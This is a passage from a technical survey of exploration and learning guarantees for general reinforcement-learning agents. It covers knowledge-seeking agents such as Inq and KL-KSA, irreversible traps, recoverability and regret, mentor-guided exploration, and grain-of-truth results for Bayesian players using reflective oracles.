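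The argument doesn't use reward, so Inq could act in any way on its other steps. It also doesn't require the environment to be stationary, have finitely many states or let the agent undo its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues stress that the first two conditions aren't needed, because ordinary exploration methods already work in Markov decision processes. Their example of an environment those methods can't handle is a conversation, in which the other person never returns to the same state.

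Cohen and colleagues say that their results hold for any prior that gives each environment positive weight, but their proof also assumes that the prior has finite entropy. This excludes some natural priors, such as Solomonoff's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which have infinite entropy. They instead use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this reduces the weight of a 1000-bit environment by a factor of $2^{10}$, ignoring the constant that makes the weights sum to one.

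If only finitely many observations are possible at each step, the exploration probability goes to zero even without finite entropy. The posterior converges, and by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the candidates that keep their weight come to agree on what will happen under Inq's own policy. The information Inq expects from its next $m$ steps therefore goes to zero under any prior. Since this information is at least $\rho_t^m V_t$, the exploration probability goes to zero too. This argument does not bound the sum, so finite entropy still matters for how much exploration to expect.

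### From predictions to reward

Inq also needs a bounded horizon to earn as much reward as possible. A horizon is bounded if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the effective horizon never exceeds some fixed number of steps $m$. Geometric discounting meets this condition because its effective horizon is constant.

Once Inq's predictions for all $m$-step plans are accurate, it misjudges the value of any policy by at most about $2\varepsilon$, of which one $\varepsilon$ comes from prediction errors and the other from the rewards after step $m$. Write $\pi^*_\mu$ for the best policy in the true environment and $\pi^*_\xi$ for the best one under the mixture. Then

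$$V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu} \;\le\; V_\xi^{\pi^*_\mu} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; V_\xi^{\pi^*_\xi} + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi^*_\xi} + 4\varepsilon.$$

Inq follows $\pi^*_\xi$ except when it explores, and its total probability of exploring goes to zero. If that probability is 0.001 per step, for example, Inq has a 96 percent chance of getting through an effective horizon of 44 steps without exploring. As the probability shrinks, Inq's value approaches that of $\pi^*_\xi$, so its shortfall goes to zero with probability one. This is strong optimality. Deterministic agents cannot achieve it in every computable environment because they are committed to any long experiment they start, whereas Inq has only a small chance of completing a long experiment even as it takes the first step.

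The bounded horizon is necessary for this proof, though perhaps not for the result. If the agent cares about ever longer stretches of the future, its predictions for any fixed $m$ still become accurate, but its horizon may grow faster than the range over which they are accurate. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. If they are right, the two grades of optimality differ in this respect, because Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any discount function.

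### Slow, and not computable

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, because Inq can learn nothing about two candidates until their predictions are about to differ. The bound on the sum of the $\rho_t^{m+1}$ does not determine when the exploration will occur, and for longer expeditions it is extremely weak. With 100 equally likely environments, $\eta = 1$ and $m = 6$, the bound is about 2,760. The probability of choosing a six-step expedition is never more than 1/252. At that maximum, each step adds only $252^{-7}$ to the sum, so Inq could spend about $10^{20}$ steps there without exceeding the bound. In practice it may learn much sooner, because an expedition often prescribes the same action as a shorter expedition or the reward-seeking policy, and the proof does not account for this overlap.

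Convergence is also not uniform over $m$. Suppose a machine may have a hidden compartment that opens only when the agent pulls the right lever a certain number of times in a row, and that number always equals the machine's age. For any fixed $m$, Inq's predictions for the next $m$ steps soon become correct, because no $m$-step plan can open the compartment. But Inq may never learn whether the compartment exists if nothing else leads it to keep pulling the right lever. To find out by exploring at step $t$, it would have to choose a $t$-step expedition $t$ times in a row, with a probability of at most $1/(t^2(t+1))$ each time. A knowledge seeker that maximised its total gain over the infinite future would pull the lever for as long as necessary.

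For the class of all computable environments, Inq is not computable, and no computable agent could replace it. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic agents, and Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends the proof to random ones. This is because a computable environment can run a copy of the agent's program and reward only an action the agent is unlikely to take. The agent would then keep missing a reward that a better policy could collect every time.

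Some approximation is possible in principle. Leike and Hutter show that a finite-horizon knowledge seeker has nearly optimal versions that are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. However, no program can compute when the guesses have settled. They also construct a limit-computable variant of BayesExp that remains weakly optimal. If the list of environments is finite and each one is computable, a program can run Inq exactly, given enough time.

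### Grid-world experiments

*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes experiments that compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The agents moved around grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell in each grid contained a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when an agent entered it. Every agent started with a uniform prior over its model class. Results were averaged over 50 runs.

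Exact planning would have taken too long, so the agents planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a plan's value from randomly simulated futures. They used 600 simulations per decision and looked six steps ahead, so Inq's expeditions were at most six steps long. The discount factor was 0.99, and Inq used $\eta = 1$, after Catt and colleagues found that values up to 1 worked well.

On the small grid, all three agents earned similar rewards. On the large one, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well, and both outperformed Thompson sampling. According to Catt, a Thompson sampling agent often draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than six steps away, so it sees no reward within its planning range and moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to head for cells they have not visited.

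This suggests that the advantage came partly from the short planning range. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 459 steps to cover 99 percent of the discount weight, and an agent that could plan that far would walk towards a distant dispenser instead of wandering. The experiments measured reward, not the accuracy of the agents' predictions, so they did not test the convergence theorem directly. They used a grid where an agent can return to any cell, and Catt remarks that exploring well in such a grid only requires visiting new states. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq for environments that never repeat themselves, which the experiments did not include, so the case for Inq in those environments still rests on the proof.

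## Environments with irreversible actions

The theorem about Inq holds even if the agent cannot undo its mistakes. However, it guarantees correct predictions only for plans that are still open to the agent, so it covers less when an irreversible action rules some out, as can happen.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with an east door and a west door, and going through either one locks the other forever. Each door leads to a room with a lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and a reward of 0 otherwise. The agent considers the four combinations of lever probabilities equally likely. It goes east and pulls the lever there at every step.

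With probability one, the agent learns how good the east lever is. Two of the four environments lose all their weight, and the other two end up with a weight of 0.5 each. These two differ only in the west lever and are fully equivalent from the agent's history, so in the limit the agent correctly predicts the results of every plan it could still carry out. The convergence claim therefore holds, even though the agent never learns what the west lever would have given. No other way of exploring would have identified the true environment, because the prior has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats and the agent can gain at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, whichever door it takes.

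An agent that knew beforehand whether each lever was good would expect 0.7 per step, because at least one lever is good in three of the four environments. An agent that has to guess expects 0.5, so its expected loss grows by 0.2 per step forever. Asymptotic optimality ignores this loss because it compares the agent only with the best that is still possible. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the loss can be huge.

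A single one-way door makes the order of exploration matter. Suppose the hall contains a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the door leads to a room where a lamp is either red or green. The expected information gain is 0.37 for the first pull of the lever and 0.69 for going through the door. An agent that always takes the most informative next step therefore goes through the door first and never learns about the lever. If it first pulled the lever until rewards and failures differed by three, it would leave with odds of 729 to 1 in favor of one of the two reward probabilities, and it would still see the lamp. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies an agent that has a limited number of steps to learn a Markov chain's transition probabilities. It concludes that planning is essential for optimal exploration when some states,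 such as absorbing states, restrict the agent's later control.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for conditions under which an agent can make up for its early errors. They measure success by average reward over time. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average that was possible at the start. The environment with two doors is not recoverable when one lever is better than the other.

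Recovery also has to be fast. Suppose one agent has acted badly for $k$ steps and then learns the truth, while another has acted optimally from the start. In a value-stable environment, the first agent can catch up with the second except for a loss that is a vanishing fraction of $k$. Let $r^*_i$ be a sequence of rewards whose average tends to the best possible, and $r_i$ the rewards of the agent that switches to a good policy at step $k$. The condition is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

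$$P\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} (r^*_i - r_i) > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; h_{<k}\Big) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)/k \to 0$ as $k$ grows and $\sum_n \varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ is finite. Neither function may depend on what happened in the first $k$ steps. A Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable if the agent can get from any state to any other.

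Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible average reward in all of them, with probability one. The policy acts on a working hypothesis and occasionally tests a rival that predicts a higher average reward, by following the rival's best policy for a while. If the higher reward arrives, the result counts against the working hypothesis. Otherwise, it counts against the rival. The policy drops an environment when its likelihood becomes too small compared with the mixture's. By the martingale argument, the true environment's likelihood stays above some fixed fraction of the mixture's, so the policy can lower its threshold a few times and then never drop the true environment again.

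The working hypothesis is eventually either the true environment or one that is equivalent to it "on the current history". Because the policy produces that history, this is closer to on-policy equivalence than to full equivalence. The agent may remain wrong about actions that no promising candidate recommends.

An example shows why slow recovery isn't enough. In environment $\nu_0$, lever $a$ always pays 1 and lever $b$ pays nothing. In environment $\nu_s$, lever $b$ pays 2 once the agent has pulled $a$ at least $s$ times and has then pulled $b$ more times in a row than it has ever pulled $a$. After 1000 pulls of $a$, the agent needs 1001 pulls of $b$ in a row to find out whether $b$ will pay. It has to repeat such tests forever, because $s$ may be larger than any number it has tried. If $\nu_0$ is true, more than half of the agent's pulls have earned nothing by the end of each test, so its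 average repeatedly falls below 0.5, although it could be 1. No policy succeeds in all these environments, even though each of them allows recovery. For environments that are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove that the average can come arbitrarily close to the best infinitely often, but it may drop in between.

They also have a result for environments with irreversible actions. Let $W$ be the highest average reward the agent can still guarantee after the worst possible history. Under a similar stability condition, some policy averages at least $W$ in every environment of a countable class. If one of the two rooms has a good lever and the other a bad one, $W$ is 0.1, which even the unluckiest agent gets anyway. If the agent can destroy itself and then earns nothing, $W$ is zero and the guarantee is trivial.

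### Recovery and regret

Leike and colleagues define recoverability for discounted reward. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi^*_\mu}}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The first term is the best value available at step $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally so far. The second is the best value available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$, however bad.

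This condition connects asymptotic optimality to regret, which is the expected total reward that the agent has lost after $m$ steps compared with the best policy for those steps:

$$R_m = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

Leike and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable, then $R_m/m$ goes to zero. The result also requires positive discount weights that never increase and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than $t$. Optimality in mean implies that the agent's value approaches the best value possible from its current position. Recoverability implies that this best value approaches the best value possible from an optimal agent's position. The second step fails in the two rooms. If only the west lever is good, the regret of an agent in the east room grows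 by 0.8 per step, however well it acts there.

Recoverability is a surprisingly strict condition under geometric discounting. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step at home and, after straying, needs two steps without reward to get back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses 19 percent of its discounted future reward by having to return, however old it is. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ instead, the horizon grows like $\sqrt t$, and at step 10,000 the agent loses only about 1 percent.

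The result for Thompson sampling requires only the true environment to be recoverable. The corresponding result for a Bayes-optimal agent requires every candidate environment to be recoverable, because otherwise a dogmatic prior could deter the agent from exploring. The Bayes-optimal agent must also know in advance how many steps count.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a related condition for Markov decision processes. It requires every state to be "escapable", meaning the agent can leave it and reach the states that the optimal policy keeps visiting. The paper's example of a failure is a robot that cannot recover from being destroyed.

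### An agent that has to try everything

Leike and colleagues remark that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because one might contain "hidden treasure". *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, develops this idea into a theorem about agents that are strongly optimal in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true environment, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability one.

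An event is accessible if a situation keeps recurring from which some computable policy, followed for $k$ steps, would cause the event with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. A program must be able to tell from the history whether the situation has arisen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because a person or an autopilot in that state would have lost a great deal of ability. The term also covers an agent that has locked itself in a safe and pleasant room.

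The No Heaven assumption is that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1. The assumption allows occasional rewards of 1, but not an endless run of them.

For the proof, suppose that each press of a red button destroys the agent with probability 0.01, and that the agent presses it $n$ times and then never again. Let $\nu$ be an environment identical to the true one until press $n+1$, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, and the agent sees the same things in it as in the true one. In $\nu$, the agent could get a value of 1 by pressing the button once more. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount. Its shortfall in $\nu$ therefore does not go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. So the agent must keep pressing for as long as it can. Its chance of surviving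 100 presses is 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 1000 is about 0.004 percent.

The argument extends to dangers that take several steps. If the agent takes the first step infinitely often, it is infinitely often in a position to take the second, and the same reasoning applies to the second step.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, for events that are accessible at a positive fraction of steps. Their proof works if a single action can cause the event, but it has a gap for longer sequences. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and eight unrewarded presses in a row destroy the agent. Even if the eighth press led to a reward of 1 forever, starting the sequence would be worth only $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. It still has to press once now and then, in case a single press is rewarded. If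 the eighth press did lead to that reward, stopping after one press would lose value, but the agent can do this so rarely that its average loss still tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can therefore survive in this environment.

The convergence claim itself leads to the same danger, even without the No Heaven assumption. Let $\nu$ be identical to the true environment except that the next press of the button plays a tune. An agent that has stopped pressing sees the same history in both environments, so its forecast for a press cannot converge to the truth in both. An agent whose predictions for every plan become correct in every computable environment must therefore keep pressing the button.

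Both arguments depend on a very large model class. If the button's effect never changes in any candidate model, the agent can learn that effect from a limited number of presses. But it then has no guarantee in environments where the effect changes, and even one press may do irreversible harm.

### Knowledge seekers and traps

Orseau and colleagues show that their knowledge-seeking agent, KL-KSA, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent in such a trap has nothing left to learn, so entering one means giving up all the information available outside. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that an agent whose only goal is to predict its future correctly might instead enter a trap on purpose, because its observations there would be the same whatever it did.

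But KL-KSA may only postpone the danger. Suppose a token is hidden in one of 100 boxes, and the agent can also press a button that it thinks will destroy it with probability 0.9 and do nothing with probability 0.1. Finding the token provides 4.61 nats of information, and pressing the button provides an expected 0.33. If the agent presses the button first, it can expect a total of $0.33 + 0.1 \times 4.61 \approx 0.79$ nats. If it finds the token first, it can expect 4.93, so it searches the boxes first. It then presses the button because it has nothing else left to learn about.

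For priors with finite entropy, the proof that KL-KSA's predictions converge requires the information still to be gained to go to zero, which can't happen while the button remains available and untested. Such an agent permanently avoids only traps it is already certain about or can no longer explore.

Inq is more reckless because it counts the information it gains during an expedition but ignores what it will be unable to learn afterwards. Opening one of the 100 boxes has an expected information gain of 0.056, so pressing the button is the most informative single action. With $\eta = 1$, Inq presses it with a probability of at least 0.32 at every step, which gives it about a 90 percent chance of doing so within six steps.

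KL-KSA's caution also does not depend on reward. A locked room that never gives any reward but always offers something new to learn is not a trap for KL-KSA. It would prefer that room to a dull one that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

### Guarantees that permit caution

An agent can survive by giving up asymptotic optimality, as the reward-maximising Bayesian agent does when it stops experimenting. In an example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter, one lever always pays 0.5, and another may start to pay 1 at some unknown step. Under their prior, the agent tries the second lever early on, but if that lever still pays nothing at step 100, the agent gives it only a 1/103 chance of ever paying and doesn't try it again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this behaviour reasonable, given the alternative. But the agent's caution depends entirely on its prior, and a bad prior could make it take a fatal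 risk at once.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that avoids part of this dependence. In the experiments, one arm of a bandit gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the world may be safe or risky. The agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case value. Its caution therefore doesn't depend on a guess about how likely the risky world is. If the world is safe, the agent can lose reward by planning for the worst, and it may never discover that its caution was unnecessary.

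Another approach is to have an adviser do the exploring. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an environment with finitely many, fully observed states, where the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the adviser take that action there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter report that the agent's total regret is finite if the adviser always has a positive probability of choosing the best action. This method cannot work in environments that never return to the same state.

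For environments with irreversible actions, Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The probability that it does so depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy, much as Inq's exploration depends on expected information. If Mentee's priors over environments and mentor policies have finite entropy and include the truth, the probability of handing over control goes to zero. If the horizon is also bounded, Mentee's value is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's, with probability one.

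Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

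Mentee achieves much less than the convergence claim describes. Its predictions become correct for its own policy and the mentor's, but not for every plan, so if the mentor never opens the west door, Mentee may never learn what is behind it. Mentee is also safe only while the mentor is in control. When it acts for itself, it may still walk into a trap that the mentor avoided if it has not learned from the mentor's behaviour that the trap is there.

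## Whether the true environment can belong to the model class

Almost every result so far assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's candidates. This assumption is easy to satisfy when the environment is a machine with two levers, but much harder when the environment contains the agent itself or other agents who are learning about that agent.

### Players who learn about each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gave conditions under which several Bayesian agents learn to predict one another. The players repeat the same game forever. At each step they act simultaneously, see one another's actions, and receive payoffs that depend only on that step's actions. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the others' policies. It starts with a prior over those policies, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted payoff. The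 prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the policies that the others actually follow.

In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability one, play eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the play of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

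Each player's environment includes the other players' policies. That environment has positive weight, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the player's forecasts merge with the truth. Each player then chooses a best response to nearly correct forecasts, which is almost what an equilibrium requires.

These forecasts are on-policy, so a player may be wrong forever about how the others would react to something it never does. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains how Kalai and Lehrer resolved this problem in a second paper. Suppose player 1 always cooperates because it thinks player 2 would punish any lapse, although player 2 would forgive it. If we replace player 2's policy with one that does punish lapses, both players still take the same actions, and player 1's belief becomes correct. So the players converge to the path of an equilibrium, but not necessarily to equilibrium policies,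 and a false belief can keep them on that path. If the players are patient, there are usually many such paths, some much worse for everyone than others.

A small class of policies for the prisoner's dilemma shows what a grain of truth requires. In this game, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Let policy $g_t$ cooperate until step $t$, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes that the other follows one of these policies only has to decide when to defect first, so its best response is also one of these policies, whatever its prior. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then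 copies the other player's last action, the best response is no longer in the class.

### Best responses that fall outside the class

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. The best response is to work out from past rounds which side the other player is more likely to show, and then play a definite action. Each player's actions then depend on the history, so neither behaves as the other believes. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one. The same problem arises with richer beliefs. *Belief Learning* reports that if each player believes the other remembers only the last $k$ rounds, the best response needs a memory of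 more than $k$ rounds.

Nachbar's general argument uses what he calls an evil twin. In matching pennies, the evil twin of any policy $\sigma$ for player 1 is a policy for player 2 that computes which side $\sigma$ is more likely to show next and shows the other. Against this twin, $\sigma$ wins at most half the rounds on average. Suppose player 1 gives the twin positive weight, follows $\sigma$ and learns to predict what the twin will do. Player 1 could then win the next round almost certainly by matching the twin, and half of all later rounds on average by tossing a fair coin. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this strategy is worth about 0.55, while $\sigma$ is worth at most about 0.5. So $\sigma$ isn't a best response to player 1's beliefs.

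If a program can compute $\sigma$, another program can approximate $\sigma$'s twin well enough. Therefore, no computable policy is a best response to a prior that gives positive weight to every computable policy.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, had already shown that in many games, if beliefs are diverse enough, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not choose. The published 2005 version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* proves for a large class of games that no beliefs and sets of policies can meet three conditions together:

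- Players who follow policies from these sets learn to predict each other.
- The sets are diverse, so that if they contain a policy they also contain certain simple variations on it.
- Each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs.

The result still holds if the players randomise and settle for policies that are only nearly optimal.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing best response to the class leads to an endless series of additions. If player 1's best response joins the class that player 2 considers, player 2's mixture changes, and so does player 2's best response. That new policy may be missing from player 1's class, and adding it changes player 1's best response in turn. The players need a fixed point, a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs over it.

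Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found an obstacle that doesn't depend on the choice of prior. Suppose the prizes in matching pennies are an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. If both players predict well, they can't both play definite actions, because one of them would foresee a loss and switch. So at least one must randomise, which a rational player does only if both actions have exactly the same expected value.

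If player B predicts heads with probability 0.127, for example, B will randomize only if B's tastes satisfy one particular equation. At any step, B could have reached only finitely many predictions, and tastes drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy one of finitely many equations with probability zero. So both players always play definite actions, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly. Foster and Young extend this to players who plan ahead, proving that in some games, with probability one, some player's mean squared prediction error never goes to zero.

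This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because a continuum of possible tastes leads to a continuum of possible policies, and the opponent's actual policy can have prior probability zero. An outsider may not notice that the players never learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, for example, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still approach their equilibrium values.

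### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large class that contains its own best responses. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. Programs can query the oracle about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. The given program may itself query the oracle, so some queries concern the oracle's own answers.

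A program that queries the oracle about its own output creates a paradox only if the oracle must give a definite answer. Consider a program that queries whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the query's threshold $p$, here one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

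The class consists of every policy and environment that a program can compute with random bits and access to the oracle. It is countable and includes everything computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof that it also contains the best responses. A program can find any other program's output probabilities to any precision by querying the oracle with successive values of $p$. It can therefore estimate a mixture over the class and the value $V$ of each action under that mixture.

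Estimates alone can't settle a tie between two actions, $a$ and $b$, because no finite precision shows that two values are equal. Instead, the agent describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + V(a) - V(b)\big)$$

and asks whether this exceeds one half. If the answer is yes, it takes $a$, and otherwise $b$. When the values differ, the answer picks the better action. When they are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal. The whole procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the best response belongs to the class.

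In matching pennies, two patient calculators of this kind can play randomly, so Nachbar's theorem does not apply to them. Wyeth and colleagues attribute this to a further condition in the theorem, that every random policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart which only takes actions the random one takes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class contains random policies without such a counterpart. Foster and Young's argument also fails, because a countable class cannot include payoffs with arbitrary real-number perturbations, so exact ties remain possible.

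No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that one is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce answers that converge to the oracle's. The program extends partial oracles, each of which answers a finite number of questions to a limited precision, and backtracks whenever it can't extend one consistently.

### What the players learn

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supply the proof, showing that in any computable repeated game whose rules the players know, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over the oracle's class come to play approximately as in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

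If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Suppose one player repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note that dogmatic priors can keep both players on such policies, because each believes that any deviation would end its rewards forever. Each learns to predict the other, but the loser never deviates, even though it could win every round for as long as the winner kept to its pattern.

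Thompson sampling avoids this problem, as it did for a single agent. If every player uses it over the oracle's class, then in any computable game the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response goes to one. The game does not have to repeat, and the players do not have to know at the start that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues show that these policies can be limit computable.

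To also get correct predictions for every plan, one could instead use Inq with the oracle's class. If the game is computable and the other players' policies are in the class, then the environment that Inq faces is in the class too. The theorem about Inq then applies unchanged, given a prior with finite entropy, even if the other players are also learning. If several Inqs play each other, one would also have to show that a program with the oracle can compute Inq's policy.

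All these results require every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is strong because different oracles can resolve the same self-referential questions differently, so players who share one have in effect agreed beforehand on how to end the regress that arises when they predict one another.

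### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also be uncertain about itself. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. At each step it takes the action that would be best if it went on to act as it currently predicts it will. Their analysis assumed that the agent's actual policy was one of the policies it considered, but they did not construct a class of policies with this property. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class has this property.

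Meulemans and colleagues drop the separation between agent and environment. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. This lets the agent treat its own choice as evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it gives most of its weight to universes in which both act alike, it expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates. A universal prior gives more weight to such universes because a program that describes one agent and uses that description twice is shorter than a program that describes two different agents.

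Meulemans and colleagues ensure a grain of truth with another kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. It answers questions about a single mixture over all the universes that programs can generate while consulting the inductor itself. When programs run forever without output, some probability is missing. A reflective oracle assigns this probability arbitrarily, whereas the inductor leaves it out. However, this approach requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

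With a grain of truth, the agent's joint predictions of its actions and observations merge with the truth, but only on-policy. An agent that always cooperates with its copy gets no evidence about what the copy would do if the agent defected, yet its reason for cooperating depends on that. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove convergence to what they call subjective equilibria, in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs. They need additional conditions for agreement with the true correlations between agents.

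### A world larger than the agent

A real agent is a physical part of its world, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call embedded agency. This suggests an objection to the M-closed assumption. An agent with $n$ bits of memory can't store the state of a world that has more than $n$ bits. A complete description of the world would also have to describe the agent's memory, including the description stored there, and so on without end.

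A model, in the sense used here, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's observations, and such a rule can be much shorter than a list of everything it describes. In Conway's Game of Life, a few lines of rules determine how a grid of any size develops, and enthusiasts have built working computers out of its cells. Such a computer could store the rules and the starting pattern, if that pattern was simple. It would then have a correct and complete description of the world that contains it, even though it could not store a picture of every cell.

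Self-reference doesn't prevent the true environment from belonging to the model class either. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text and compute with it, so a description doesn't have to contain an endless series of copies of itself. Wyeth and colleagues use this theorem to construct a policy that serves as a mixture over a class that includes it.

The remaining difficulty is computational. To predict the grid a million steps ahead, the computer generally has to work through every step, and each one takes it many steps of the grid's own time. It could have the right rule and still compute the consequences too late. The evil twin adds a harder limit. Giving the agent more time doesn't help if part of the world can run the agent's program and do the opposite of what it predicts.

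If an agent considers every computable environment, the true one may well be among them, but no program can compute the mixture over them. The agent can instead use a class small enough to compute with, but that class will probably not contain the true environment.

### When no candidate is true

In 1966 Robert Berk showed that in the second situation, if a passive observer sees independent draws from one distribution, then under mild conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair but the observer considers only biases of 0.6 and 0.3. Their divergences are 0.020 and 0.087, so the posterior probability of a 0.6 bias converges to one, even though that hypothesis is false.

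When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never converge. Suppose an observer tosses a fair coin, starting with equal weight on the hypotheses that the probability of heads is 0.6 and that it is 0.4. The log odds between them equal $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ times the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses this difference is typically around 100, which gives log odds of around 40, so the observer is almost certain of one hypothesis. But with probability one the difference returns to zero infinitely often, so the observer keeps switching between the hypotheses forever. Equal weights would give the correct forecast of 0.5, but Bayes' rule almost never leaves the weights equal.

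For an agent that acts, the closest candidate depends on what it does. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo made this precise in 2016. If the agent takes action $a$ a fraction $\pi(a)$ of the time, the relevant distance of a candidate $\nu$ from the truth is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid a) \,\big\|\, \nu(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs give weight only to the candidates that are closest to the truth under those same actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent's behaviour settles down, it does so at such an equilibrium. When the truth is a candidate, the smallest distance is zero, and the agent correctly predicts the results of the actions it takes, as Battigalli and colleagues described.

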